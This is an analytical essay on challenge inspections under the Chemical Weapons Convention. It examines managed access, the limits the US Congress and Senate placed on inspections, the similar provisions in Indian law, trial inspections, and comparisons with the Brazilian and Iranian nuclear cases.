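Random choice is easy to misuse. In a fictional inspection written for the 2002 workshop, the hosts allow the team into five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. All five are empty and dimly lit. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area and asks to see it, but the hosts refuse because it was not among the five. Workshop participants thought the team was probably wrong to accept random choice there. They considered it most useful for buildings that look alike and serve the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. Several suggested the team should first have walked through the laboratory with every door open and then chosen five rooms to examine closely.

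Restrictions on sampling can also make the results useless to inspectors. Inspectors bring a gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer, a machine that separates a mixture and identifies its ingredients. To protect trade secrets, "blinding" software withholds part of the results. The host and the inspection team negotiate which of its five settings to use. On the strictest, the team's chemist sees only whether the sample contains a chemical from Schedule 1, the treaty list that includes the main nerve agents. The machine does not identify the chemical or show how closely it matches the reference data, and the chemist cannot be sure that the machine is working properly. Workshop participants proposed running the analysis in front of the hosts instead, so that the hosts could watch how the team handled the results and the chemist could still use them.

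The host and the inspectors negotiate how much access to allow to each place, but Part X does not settle what happens if they disagree about a particular room. By contrast, if they have not agreed on the site's boundary after 72 hours, the host's proposed boundary applies. According to Tucker, the host can use a managed access technique only if the inspectors agree to it. The treaty text is less clear, because it also gives the host a "right to take measures". In practice, the host decides whether the inspectors get in. The inspectors' main leverage is their report, in which they must assess whether they had enough access to carry out their task.

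### What the host owes in return

The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account "any constitutional obligations it may have" regarding property rights or searches and seizures. Under the rules in BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, for example, the US government would seek a criminal warrant if a private owner refused entry. The clause lets a host respect its own constitution but does not give it a general power to turn inspectors away.

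The host may not use the constitutional clause, or its right to protect national security, to conceal a violation. This ban alone does little to help an inspector facing a covered object, because an innocent host and a guilty one can both say that the cover protects a military secret. The inspector cannot tell whether the host is lying without knowing something about what is underneath.

The duty to offer alternative means addresses this problem, and Part X extends it to individual places and objects. If inspectors cannot fully examine a building, container or vehicle, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that it is not being used for the suspected violation. For example, the host could lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

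The host can choose the evidence that reveals the least, as long as that evidence is relevant to the accusation. If the inspectors want to know whether a locked room contains gas shells, a tax record for the building will not help much. A view of the whole floor from the doorway might answer the question without revealing what is on the computer screens. The duty requires only a reasonable effort, which is a weakness because a host can comply and still leave the inspectors unsure.

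Inspectors must use only the methods they need to clarify the suspected violation, starting wherever possible with the least intrusive ones they consider acceptable. They may not seek or record clearly unrelated information unless the host asks them to, and they cannot keep anything they collect that later proves irrelevant. These rules give the host some protection even where it has covered nothing.

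### An inspection at a secret aircraft plant

Suppose a member state is building a secret military aircraft at a remote government plant. The plant makes no chemicals that the CWC requires the state to declare, so the OPCW has never visited. Another government requests a challenge inspection, claiming that the plant holds shells filled with sarin, a nerve agent. The site has an assembly hall, a paint shop, 12 identical storage sheds and a waste-water outlet.

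In one possible timeline, the host learns the location at 8 p.m. on Monday, and the inspectors land at 8 a.m. on Tuesday. If the host uses all the time the treaty allows, the team reaches the site at 8 p.m. on Wednesday and gets inside at 8 p.m. on Saturday. The team must then finish by 8 a.m. the following Wednesday, unless the host agrees to an extension.

The host's staff first have to decide what needs protection. The secrets are the aircraft's shape, its engine intakes and the coating that makes it harder to detect by radar. Workers build a frame around the aircraft and hang sheets from it, because sheets laid directly on the wings would show their outline. They remove drawings from the offices and log off the design computers. The staff leave the sheds as they are because they contain ordinary spare parts. British officials had found in trial inspections that openness about harmless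 areas made a host more credible.

Meanwhile, inspectors outside the boundary watch the gates and sample the soil and waste water. If lorries were carrying shells away, the team would have a good chance of catching any that left after Wednesday evening. It has to rely on the host's records for earlier departures, and the host does not have to start keeping them until 12 hours after the team lands.

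On Saturday the team asks to enter all 12 sheds. The host suggests that the team choose four at random. If only one shed contained shells, the inspectors would have a one-in-three chance of finding it that way. Random selection would make more sense if every shed held secret equipment. The host has nothing to hide in these sheds, so it agrees to open all 12. The inspectors find crates of aircraft parts inside.

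The assembly hall is more difficult. The sheets could hide a large number of shells, so the host has to show there are none behind them. It offers to let one inspector go through without a camera to look at the floor beneath the aircraft, while the sheets still hide the wings and engines. The team accepts, although one inspector is less likely than a group to notice something unusual.

The inspector sees two long containers hanging under the aircraft. An aircraft that could carry chemical weapons is not itself a chemical weapon, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. But a spray tank designed to kill people with a toxic chemical is one, even if it is empty. The host therefore has to address the containers separately, so it lets the inspector examine their openings and internal pipes, which show that they are fuel tanks.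 It does not have to disclose the aircraft's range or what its coating is made of.

The team must also choose its samples carefully. Tucker reports an OPCW estimate that inspectors can realistically process only two soil or wipe samples, two or three liquid samples and one or two waste-water samples on site. The team takes wipes from a shed and the assembly hall, two liquid samples from drums in the paint shop and one waste-water sample. To be confident of having results before it leaves, the team should collect the samples at least 48 hours before the inspection ends. That gives it until 8 a.m. on Monday, 36 hours after it first entered.

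A full analysis of the paint could reveal how the host makes the aircraft's coating, so the host asks the chemist to look only for chemicals on the treaty's lists and their breakdown products. This restriction is reasonable because the accusation concerns sarin, which is on the lists. The strictest blinding setting would be harder to justify, because it would prevent the inspectors from telling whether a positive result meant sarin or another listed agent. The host and the inspectors could agree on a less restrictive setting and run the analysis with a host official in the room.

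If the tests find nothing, the team can report that it entered all 12 sheds and saw no chemical munitions, and that its five samples contained no detectable listed chemicals or breakdown products. It can add that one inspector saw no shells on the floor beneath the aircraft and found that two containers were fuel tanks. It should also state that the host kept the rest of the aircraft covered and limited the sample analysis. The Executive Council could reasonably conclude from this evidence that the inspectors had found no support for the accusation.

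The team cannot rule out that the host has nerve agent, or that someone once stored sarin at the plant. Someone could have moved a small quantity before the inspectors reached the gates, and their samples covered only a few surfaces and liquids. The workshop participants warned against treating an inconclusive inspection as proof of full compliance.

If the host instead refused to let anyone behind the sheets and offered no useful alternative, the team could report that the hidden space was large enough for the suspected shells and that the host had not shown what was there. Finding nothing in the sheds or samples would not settle whether the shells were there. Nor would the refusal prove the accusation, since an innocent government might accept suspicion to keep the aircraft hidden. The workshop participants expected a real violator to make a similar calculation. They thought it would almost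 certainly keep inspectors out of a building full of chemical weapons, because refusing to cooperate would do it less political damage than being caught.

If the hall were in the United States and the IAEA asked to see it, American officials could refuse under the national security exclusion and, in the US interpretation, would not owe the agency an explanation or substitute evidence. The CWC gives the host no such exclusion. The aircraft can stay covered, but the host must still try to show that there is no sarin behind the sheets, and any failure to do so can appear in a report to every member state.

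Managed access still shows foreign inspectors where the plant is, how large it is and that it contains something worth hiding. An exclusion can protect even those facts. Managed access works only if the host can separate the secret from the evidence inspectors need. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told the workshop that the trial inspections had shown this to be possible everywhere, at least to some degree, and that owners could offer some form of access to even the most sensitive buildings.

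## What further limits did Congress place on chemical inspections?

The CWC's members agreed on managed access as a protection, and Congress added limits of its own. The Senate set conditions when it consented to ratification on 24 April 1997, five days before the convention came into force, and in October 1998 Congress passed the act that implements the convention in American law. Most of the added limits are compatible with the treaty, but the ban on sending samples abroad and the President's power to refuse an inspection conflict with it.

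### The Senate's conditions

The U.S. Senate (1997) attached 28 conditions to its consent, all "binding upon the President". Senators adopted them together (Congressional Record) and then approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 (Congressional Research Service, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2002). Many of the conditions deal with money, export controls and reports to Congress. Three directly affect what inspectors can do in the United States.

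Condition 18 required the President to certify, before completing ratification, that no sample collected in the United States under the convention would go to a laboratory abroad.

Condition 28 requires the government to get a warrant if someone with the right to refuse an inspection does so. The government needs only an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, which a judge can grant without evidence of a crime. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant based on "probable cause", the standard American police must meet to search a house.

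Under condition 12, nothing in the convention requires or authorises action that the Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States". Part X lets a host take its constitutional obligations into account when it grants access. If the United States alone interprets those obligations, it also decides, at least in its own view, how far the Part X provision reaches.

Other conditions affect the inspections that the United States might request in other countries. Condition 10 records the Senate's concern that American intelligence agencies had little confidence in their ability to monitor compliance. Condition 13 requires the President to urgently seek a challenge inspection if he finds persuasive information that another member is violating the convention in a way that threatens American security.

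Condition 5 makes such a request harder, because the request has to include the information behind the suspicion and American officials may not give the OPCW any intelligence until they have procedures to protect it. They must remove anything that could reveal a source, get clearance from the intelligence agencies, and conclude that a leak would do "no more than minimal damage". The Director of Central Intelligence could waive these steps only case by case, for a vital national security interest.

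### The implementing act

The 1998 act made the sample ban and the warrant rules permanent law. The U.S. Code's *Inspections* requires the government to ask for consent before entering, and the owner or operator may refuse "for any reason or no reason". The government may then ask a judge for a warrant, normally without the owner present.

For a routine inspection, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant if the government swears to a list of facts, including that the convention is in force, that the site is open to routine inspection and that the OPCW chose it by the proper procedure. The government does not have to suspect the owner of wrongdoing.

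A challenge inspection is harder to authorise. The government must give the judge the accusing state's evidence and any other evidence of probable cause to believe that someone has broken the act. The warrant must list the areas, documents and computers that inspectors may examine and the samples they may take. The act does not require the judge to issue this warrant promptly.

Suppose a foreign government receives an anonymous tip that a private warehouse in Ohio holds mustard gas, and asks for a challenge inspection. Under the convention, a "concern" is enough to start one unless 31 members of the Executive Council vote to stop it. If the warehouse owner refuses entry, an American judge might well find the tip too weak for a criminal warrant. If the foreign government has better evidence from a spy, it may be unwilling to show it to an American court. The inspectors could then spend their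 visit outside the fence, even though every American official had followed the law.

A warrant can also restrict inspectors once they are on site. If it covers a warehouse and they want to inspect the garage next door, the government needs the owner's consent or new authority from a judge. Part X, by contrast, lets the team revise its plan as it learns more.

The act also requires the President, when deciding whether to object to an inspector, to give great weight to a reasonable belief that the person has links to terrorism, has done something that would be a felony under US law, or would endanger the country's security or "economic well-being". No court can review the objection. An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons.

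The broadest limit, a single sentence, lets the President refuse an inspection of any American facility if he determines that it "may pose a threat" to national security, although his decision must be consistent with the goal of eliminating chemical weapons. The power covers routine inspections as well as challenge inspections. The provision does not require him to consult a judge, give the OPCW his reasons or offer it other evidence. The provision was still in the text of the U.S. Code that the Government Publishing Office authenticated in November 2025.

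### Which limits fit the treaty?

| Limit | Basis in the convention |
|---|---|
| Administrative warrant for a contested routine inspection | Little conflict, since the judge mostly checks what the convention itself requires |
| Criminal warrant for a contested challenge inspection | The Part X clause on constitutional obligations, as far as the Constitution really demands probable cause |
| Objections to individual inspectors | A right under the convention; the bar on court review affects only American law |
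| Financial, research, personnel and other data closed to inspectors | No conflict, because the act opens the data wherever the convention requires it |
| Ban on sending samples to foreign laboratories | None for a ban that covers every sample |
| President's power to refuse an inspection | None |

There is a good case that the treaty's constitutional clause permits the criminal warrant requirement, because the clause expressly mentions searches and seizures. The case is weaker if the Constitution would accept a lower standard for an international inspection than for a police search, because Congress would then have chosen to add the extra protection. If the Ohio judge refused the warrant, the government would still have to offer alternative means and make every reasonable effort to address the accusation, for instance with shipping records it already held.

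The sample ban goes further than protecting private property, which the same clause also mentions, would require. It applies even when a company is happy to send its sample abroad, and it covers samples from the government's own sites. It is also broader than ordinary managed access. A host might have good reason to keep one sensitive sample at home, but the ban keeps all samples there, whether or not they contain a secret.

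The convention provides for off-site analysis at laboratories that the OPCW designates. The Senate knew about them, since condition 3 calls for a yearly assessment of these laboratories. Inspectors can still run tests on site or use a laboratory on American soil, so the ban on sending samples abroad matters most when a result needs confirmation that other governments will trust.

The convention's clause on constitutional obligations does not support the President's power to refuse inspections, because a threat to national security is not a constitutional obligation. The convention protects national security through managed access, which still requires the host to provide some access and try to answer the accusation. The 1998 act lets the President refuse without doing either.

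### A refusal right that nobody else accepted

The exclusion in the Additional Protocol can close a building just as completely, and the United States also claims sole authority to invoke it. But the agreement itself permits the United States to use that exclusion to keep out the IAEA. A President who turned away an OPCW team under the 1998 act would be relying on American law alone, and international law does not accept a state's own statute as an excuse for breaking a treaty. The statute would still prevail in American courts, because a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty where the two conflict.

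States sometimes limit a treaty through reservations, formal statements that change how the treaty applies to them. The CWC's Article XXII forbids reservations to its articles, including the one that creates challenge inspections. The Senate reserved the right to attach them anyway, and condition 1 required the President to certify that the United States had told the other members so. The day after the vote, Clinton (1997) certified this in *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

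The notice to the other members asserted a power of the Senate in general terms. It did not mention that an American President might refuse an inspection, a power that Congress created only 18 months later. By comparison, the text that the IAEA signed contained the American exclusion.

### The critics and the government's replies

While Congress was still considering the refusal right, Amy Smithson wrote in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, winter 1998) that it "directly contradicts" the obligation to accept challenge inspections. She added that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the convention's inspection rules, which already protected their secrets. In her 1999 review, she reported that the industry had not asked for any of the exemptions.

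The Clinton administration gave two main replies on the refusal right, according to Smithson. Some officials called it standard language that would protect the country from frivolous requests. Others argued that it was harmless because no President would use it.

The first reply has some merit, because a badly founded request could go ahead with the support of only 11 members of the Executive Council. But the host would still have managed access to protect its secrets, and the Council could later make the accuser pay some of the costs if the request was abusive. The power in the act also goes well beyond blocking badly founded requests, since it applies to well-founded ones too.

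The second reply weakens the case for having the power at all. Senator Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican, told the Senate that if nobody intended to use the provision, it "merely opens the door for other nations to follow our lead". José Bustani, then head of the OPCW, warned that restrictions on inspections would seriously undermine the convention's implementation.

The dispute over samples was more technical. Senator Joe Biden called the ban "a huge loophole for countries that may violate" the convention. Smithson thought inspectors would rarely need an outside laboratory, but that its analysis could be crucial when they did. The OPCW's portable equipment searched an incomplete database and could miss a banned chemical that a full laboratory would identify.

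American officials suggested giving the OPCW a mobile laboratory built by the Defense Department. Smithson replied that the other members would have to approve it as inspection equipment, and that the OPCW had not accredited it. Even with approval and accreditation, she expected other governments to doubt an American analysis of an American sample, just as Washington would doubt a suspected violator's analysis of its own sample.

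*The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?* (Tucker 2001) called the right to refuse inspections the most damaging of three exemptions in American law. The third exemption sharply reduced the number of chemical plants that had to make declarations. According to Smithson, the act allowed a mixture to contain up to 80 percent of certain listed chemicals and still count as low concentration, although American officials had informally accepted a limit of 30 percent.

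Tucker doubted that Congress would repeal all three exemptions. He proposed that President George W. Bush promise not to use the right to refuse inspections while in office, so that a country facing an American request could not claim the same right. Bush could have made this promise quickly, but a later President could have dropped it.

### Did other countries copy the American limits?

Tucker wrote that some governments, "such as India and Russia", had begun to duplicate the American exemptions. India's law supports much of this claim.

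Section 4 of India's Chemical Weapons Convention Act of 2000 lets the central government deny an inspection that it considers against the country's national security or economic interests. These grounds are wider than the American ones, because economic interests alone are enough, but the Indian power covers only a "Chemical Weapons Production Facility", while the American one covers any facility.

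That wording could make the Indian power awkward to use. If the term has its usual meaning, India could hardly use section 4 to keep inspectors out of a suspected secret weapons plant without admitting that it was one. Section 4 also does not obviously protect a military laboratory that has never made chemical weapons.

The rule on samples is a much closer match. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000), as published by Tilak Marg, prohibits sending any sample that an inspector takes in India to a laboratory outside the country. Neither this rule nor section 4 mentions the United States, so the texts do not prove that India borrowed from Congress, but their similarity to the American act and their appearance two years after it make borrowing likely.

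The same Indian act, however, directs the national authority to negotiate managed access during a challenge inspection, according to the copy on Indian Kanoon. India, like the United States, therefore has both the convention's agreed method for protecting secrets and a power to avoid using it.

The evidence that Russia copied the 1998 act is much weaker. Tucker named no Russian statute or official statement that contained a refusal right or a sample ban. Smithson's evidence concerned how governments behaved during inspections. She reported that Russia and South Korea had repeated American arguments almost word for word to limit the tagging and sampling of their chemical munitions. India had resisted the weighing of its weapons, as American officials had resisted the weighing of large containers of chemical agent. These are signs that governments learned from American practice, but they do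 not show that Russia or South Korea copied the act.

### Why did nobody request an inspection?

The OPCW carried out about 6,600 routine inspections between April 1997 and October 2017, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2020 article by Greengarden, a Georgetown law student. The OPCW had carried out no challenge inspections by then, and Greengarden wrote that a request would be the "first ever". The article can't show whether the procedure was used between 2020 and 2026.

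By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, Britain, the United States and others had held trial challenge inspections. Washington had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States of doing so at Guantanamo Bay, as Tucker noted in the report on his workshop, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

Condition 13 requires the President to seek an inspection in serious cases, but only if he determines that the information is persuasive. He may also hold back if acting would endanger intelligence sources, provided that he explains this to the Senate and House intelligence committees. The Iranian case seemed to call for an inspection, since American intelligence officials had told Congress that Iran held several thousand tons of chemical agent. Tucker did not know why Washington had not sought one, but suggested that it might have feared exposing its intelligence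 or provoking an Iranian request to inspect an American site.

The American limits could have made that second fear worse. If Iran had asked to inspect a secret American laboratory in return, the President would have had to choose between admitting the team and using his right to refuse. Refusing would have weakened the American case against Iran. Still, the 1998 act does not explain why no other government requested an inspection. The convention had 143 members by early 2001, and American law did not stop the other 142 from requesting one anywhere outside the United States.

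Fear of an inconclusive result applies to all of them. In the introduction to his workshop report, Tucker wrote that inspectors were unlikely to find chemical shells but might find a pattern of discrepancies that strongly suggested a violation. A government that uses its political credit to request an inspection that finds nothing may make the suspect look innocent. Greengarden pointed out that the convention sets no limit on repeat requests, but a second request would be harder to justify if the first inspection found nothing.

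China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia also argued that a member could request a challenge inspection only after exhausting consultations. The treaty text contradicts this, because it encourages consultation "without prejudice" to the right to an inspection. The European Union also pointed to the drafting history, in which negotiators changed a duty to consult into advice to do so "whenever possible". Even so, a request would have led to an open dispute with these governments over the rules as well as the accused country.

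American officials tried to make challenge inspections less alarming. In January 2002 John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament that they might sometimes be the best way to resolve a concern, and rejected the view that requesting one was an abuse of political power. Tucker had warned in 2001 that each year without a request would make the first one more politically charged.

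### Syria in 2018

On 7 April 2018 a Syrian government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, and the chlorine killed about 43 people, in Greengarden's account. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme, including the Barzah research centre near Damascus. Paul Walker of Green Cross International, an environmental group, asked why governments with enough intelligence to bomb these buildings had not requested OPCW inspections of them.

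The OPCW already had a special arrangement to visit Barzah twice a year. Its last two visits before the strikes, the second in November 2017, found no chemicals listed under the convention and no activity that violated it. But Syria received more than five weeks' warning before the first visit, partly because it asked for a delay on security grounds, and the inspectors did not see every area. Greengarden argued that a challenge inspection would have given Syria less time to move evidence and let an American observer follow the work.

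He also thought the request would survive a vote. At least 12 members of the Executive Council had backed the air strikes and condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons. If none of them voted to block the inspection, opponents would have at most 29 of the 31 votes they needed.

His answer to the risk of retaliation is less convincing. He suggested that several countries make a joint request, and expected the Council to block any Syrian request in return as frivolous. But the same voting rule would help Syria, because its request against the United States would go ahead if its allies kept just 11 members from voting to block it. The President could use his right to refuse the inspection, but he would then be defying the convention during a campaign to make Syria obey it.

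Greengarden argued that the United States would not have to expose secret sources, because thousands of videos from Syria showed chemical attacks and their victims. The videos were good evidence that someone had used chemical weapons, but much less useful for showing which building had held the weapons. A country requesting a challenge inspection has to name a place. The governments that chose the missile targets presumably had other information, which they may not have wanted to share.

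Chlorine made a clear result even harder to obtain. It has many lawful uses, and possessing it breaks the convention only if someone intends it as a weapon. An inspector who found full cylinders at Barzah would still have had to connect them to an attack. Testing only for chemicals on the treaty's lists would not help, since chlorine is not on them. Greengarden hoped inspectors could find unusual chlorine compounds in wood, concrete or soil, but analyzing such faint traces might require a full laboratory. If Syria had refused to let the samples leave the country, it could have cited American and Indian law.

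Other tools were available. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission to Douma, which concluded in 2019 that the attack had probably involved a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine. The mission could examine the scene but had no mandate to search places where Syria might be making or storing weapons, or to say who was responsible. The United States had already sanctioned 271 employees of the agency that ran Barzah. Jean Pascal Zanders, a chemical weapons specialist, told Greengarden that governments wanted to return to "business as usual" as the war wound down.

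Greengarden's list of possible objections to a request includes Syrian obstruction, retaliation, exposed intelligence and an inspection that finds nothing, but not the American right of refusal. On this evidence, Congress's limits probably made challenge inspections somewhat less attractive to Washington, while the political drawbacks and the likelihood of an unclear answer were the main reasons no member requested one.

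## Can inspectors reach a sound conclusion when access is managed?

Inspectors can reach a sound conclusion under managed access if they can take the measurements they need without seeing the secret information. No government had requested a real challenge inspection by October 2017, so the evidence comes from trial inspections and from two nuclear disputes, in Brazil and Iran.

Governments held more than 40 trial inspections while they were negotiating the CWC. The hosts wrote most of the reports, and many hosts wanted to show that the treaty could work without exposing their secrets. The reports are more useful on protecting secrets than on catching violators, because a host that is complying learns little about how well a violator could hide.

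### British trials at nuclear weapons sites

By November 1990 Britain had completed six practice challenge inspections in two years, all at government-owned sites. A defence minister told Parliament that they tested whether Britain could demonstrate compliance and still protect its security interests (Hansard, 1990). Britain had given the other negotiators the results that July in *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (United Kingdom, 1990).

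Graham Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, described the trials in *Inspections on Request* (1990). In the early trials, the hosts granted access a little at a time. Inspectors would argue their way into a building, find it empty and become more suspicious. The hosts then devised Random Selective Access to let the inspectors decide where to go. The CWC now allows a similar random choice.

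One trial took place at a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons. The inspectors could enter any 20 percent of the bunkers in a high-security area, and some of the bunkers they picked contained nuclear weapons. They waited outside while the hosts' staff masked sensitive features, and the staff had to pass checks to show that they were not removing anything. The inspectors had no portable equipment for testing what was inside a weapon. Cooper thought such equipment would have made it simple to show that the payloads were not chemical.

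At a site that designed and produced nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided the most sensitive building into about 40 zones, whose boundaries did not always follow the walls. Inspectors could choose up to eight. Staff covered many objects inside, but only where the hosts judged the covered object or area too small to hide anything relevant to the CWC. The hosts split some very sensitive zones again and offered a second random choice.

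The method protected the secrets well. The inspectors, one of whom was a nuclear scientist, could not work out what the building was for or what quantities and types of material it handled.

The trials provide much less evidence about detection. Cooper wrote that the free choice of bunkers showed the inspectors that no bunker held chemical weapons, because the hosts could not have predicted their choices. Unpredictable choices make hiding weapons risky, but a host could still take the risk and succeed. Neither Cooper nor the minister mentions a trial in which the hosts hid mock weapons for the inspectors to find, which would have shown how often a team missed them.

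The inspection teams were also small. According to Tucker, trials in Britain and seven other countries used about ten people each, while the fictional inspection at the 2002 workshop needed 30 for a 700-acre chemical complex.

Britain continued this work after 1990. CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*, a document index, lists 1991 reports on two joint trials with Germany and on trials at civil chemical plants. Since 2007, the UK-Norway Initiative (2012) has run exercises on managed access to highly sensitive facilities, with nuclear disarmament in mind.

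### What can a random choice of rooms show?

Suppose a site has 100 rooms, 10 of them hold evidence of a violation, and inspectors may enter any 20 they choose. The chance that the first room they pick is clean is 90 in 100. If it is, the chance that the second is also clean is 89 in 99, and so on down to 71 in 81 for the twentieth. Multiplying the 20 fractions gives about 0.095, the chance that the inspectors miss every room with evidence, so they have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one.

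Now suppose the host may first withhold 10 rooms of its choice. A guilty host will withhold the 10 with evidence. The inspectors will still choose 20 rooms at random from the remaining 90, but all 90 are clean, so their chance of finding anything falls to zero.

| Rooms or zones | With evidence | Withheld by a guilty host | Entered | Chance of finding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 90% |
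| 100 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 70% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0% |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| 40 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 61% |
| 40 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 20% |

The last two rows use the numbers from the British component site. If a violator had kept a small stock of nerve agent in a single zone, inspectors would have missed it four times out of five. A one-in-five risk of exposure might still deter some governments. If inspectors made a new random choice on each visit and the stock never moved, they would have an 89 percent chance of finding it within ten visits. But a challenge inspection is likely to be a single visit.

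When a host withholds rooms, extra access elsewhere cannot make up for it. If 10 of 100 rooms are closed, inspectors who enter 40 of the other 90 instead of 20 still learn nothing about those 10. Any alternative means of verification the host offers must therefore concern the closed rooms.

If inspectors name their rooms a day in advance, a guilty host can empty them. At the British air base, staff went into the bunkers after the inspectors had chosen, so the checks at the doors were essential.

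### What did the American trials reveal?

American officials were more worried about what inspectors could learn. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994) drew on a study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The laboratory analysed several mock inspections at industrial plants and sensitive government sites, including nuclear and rocket-motor factories, and concluded that inspectors could easily learn classified information.

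In one experiment the team took samples only from outside a rocket propellant plant. According to Kathleen Bailey of Livermore, analysis of the samples revealed classified ingredients, including oxidisers and chemicals that control how fast the propellant burns. She warned that removing samples from the site would allow many kinds of analysis. Her warning may help explain why the Senate later banned the export of samples.

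The Clinton administration replied that the final treaty largely addressed these weaknesses but accepted that some risk would always remain. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence was not fully reassured. It pointed out that the treaty expressly allows sampling at the perimeter, and it expected some classified or company secrets to be lost there.

Another trial, in September 1990, simulated a challenge inspection at a Monsanto herbicide plant in Luling, Louisiana. The team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant and whose job was to see how much confidential information he could pick up by eye. He deduced part of the production process by looking around and reading plant records. The managers said the inspection had compromised important technology for handling materials.

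The administration called the scenario unrealistic because the engineer had spent two and a half days on spying, with no inspection duties and less supervision than the rest of the team. The criticisms are fair, although a real spy on an inspection team would also have chemical training and would try to look busy. The engineer learned partly from the records, so the trial also shows why a host might want to restrict access to them.

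By 1994 the Pentagon's On-Site Inspection Agency had held 35 full mock inspections at military sites and contractors' plants to prepare for the CWC. The first real inspections of American industry went better than the Luling trial. GAO's *Arms Control* (2000), testimony from Congress's audit office, found that the first seven companies inspected under the convention were generally able to protect their proprietary information. These were routine inspections, so they provide little evidence about how a search for a hidden weapon would go.

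### Could inspectors catch a determined violator?

The American intelligence agencies that doubted their own ability to monitor the CWC also thought, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, that a violator could use the delays and managed access rules to thwart an inspection of an undeclared site. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency largely agreed, but stressed that a violator could deny inspectors only "definitive evidence", and only by abusing the rules.

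The administration expected inspections to make cheating riskier, and inspectors to report how far the host had cooperated. It did not promise that they would find violations, and thought a violator was unlikely to leave them a "smoking gun" under any inspection system.

Full access has limits as well. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq could photograph, sample and read documents without restriction. Karen Jansen, an American army officer who had led one of the teams, argued that the inspectors had proved a cheat could be caught. She wrote that a trained inspector can tell when something is "not quite right". Iraq had hidden equipment for enriching uranium and kept machinery for making chemical bomb casings in a sugar factory in Mosul.

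An American intelligence estimate was more pessimistic about the same inspections. The analysts thought that even this much access might fail to uncover activity a country was determined to hide, and they doubted that further visits would ever produce an accurate count of Iraq's chemical weapons. Both readings can be true, because inspectors can find some of what a state has hidden without being able to show that they have found it all. Managed access makes that even harder to show.

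Jansen's confidence in inspectors' instincts is harder to justify when access is managed. In the British trials, innocent hosts made inspectors suspicious by keeping them out of empty buildings. Tucker records that inspectors also became suspicious when a host seemed too helpful. Suspicion is a good reason to ask for more evidence, but inspectors who rely on it in a report could accuse an innocent government.

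### Brazil's covered centrifuges

Brazil built a plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, to enrich uranium for reactor fuel. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. The same process can make material for weapons. As a state without nuclear weapons, Brazil could not claim a national security exclusion.

In 2004 Brazil refused to let inspectors see its centrifuges. It had put panels around them and said it was protecting its own design. Later that year the two sides agreed that the centrifuges could stay hidden, while inspectors would see more of the surrounding pipes and valves and keep track of the uranium.

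The compromise suited the IAEA's main purpose, which was to determine whether Brazil was diverting uranium or enriching it beyond the declared level. Inspectors can check much of this by weighing the uranium that enters and leaves and measuring its enrichment. The weights of total uranium and of uranium-235 must both balance.

Natural uranium contains about 0.71 percent uranium-235. If 1,000 kilograms enter an enrichment plant that produces fuel at 4 percent and waste at 0.3 percent, inspectors should find about 111 kilograms of fuel and 889 kilograms of waste. If they find only 100 kilograms of fuel and the expected amount of waste, 11 kilograms are missing. Some of it might still be inside the pipes, but the operator has to account for it. Inspectors can detect the gap without seeing the centrifuges.

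The uranium accounts are reliable only if inspectors know every point where material can enter or leave. Brazil could in theory have fed in undeclared uranium and removed the product through a hidden pipe, and the declared cylinders would still have balanced, so the inspectors' view of the pipes and valves was very important. Wipe samples offer a further check, since particles enriched well above the declared level would be hard to explain.

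Some outside analysts suspected that the panels hid technology that Brazil had bought or copied from abroad. Weighing uranium cannot show where a machine came from, and it gives only indirect evidence of how much the plant could produce if Brazil decided to make weapons material. The arrangement at Resende was sound for checking how declared uranium was used, but weaker for judging the technology.

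### Who took the samples at Parchin?

The IAEA wanted to know whether Iran had carried out tests relevant to a nuclear bomb at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. Reuters' *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site* reports that Western intelligence dated the tests to more than a decade before 2015, and that Iran called the intelligence fabricated. Inspectors had last visited Parchin in 2005.

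In September 2015 Iranian staff wiped surfaces at the suspect location and gave the samples to the IAEA. CBS News' *IAEA chief defends controversial Iran inspection technique* reported that a draft agreement seen by the Associated Press provided for video and still cameras to monitor the staff. The IAEA also used satellite positioning to track the work, according to *Iran Submits Samples from Parchin to IAEA* (Erdbrink and Sanger, 2015).

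Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, defended the arrangement in *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*. He said the agency had let states' representatives do such work before, in certain circumstances. The samples came from places of interest to the agency, which could confirm the integrity of the process and the authenticity of the samples.

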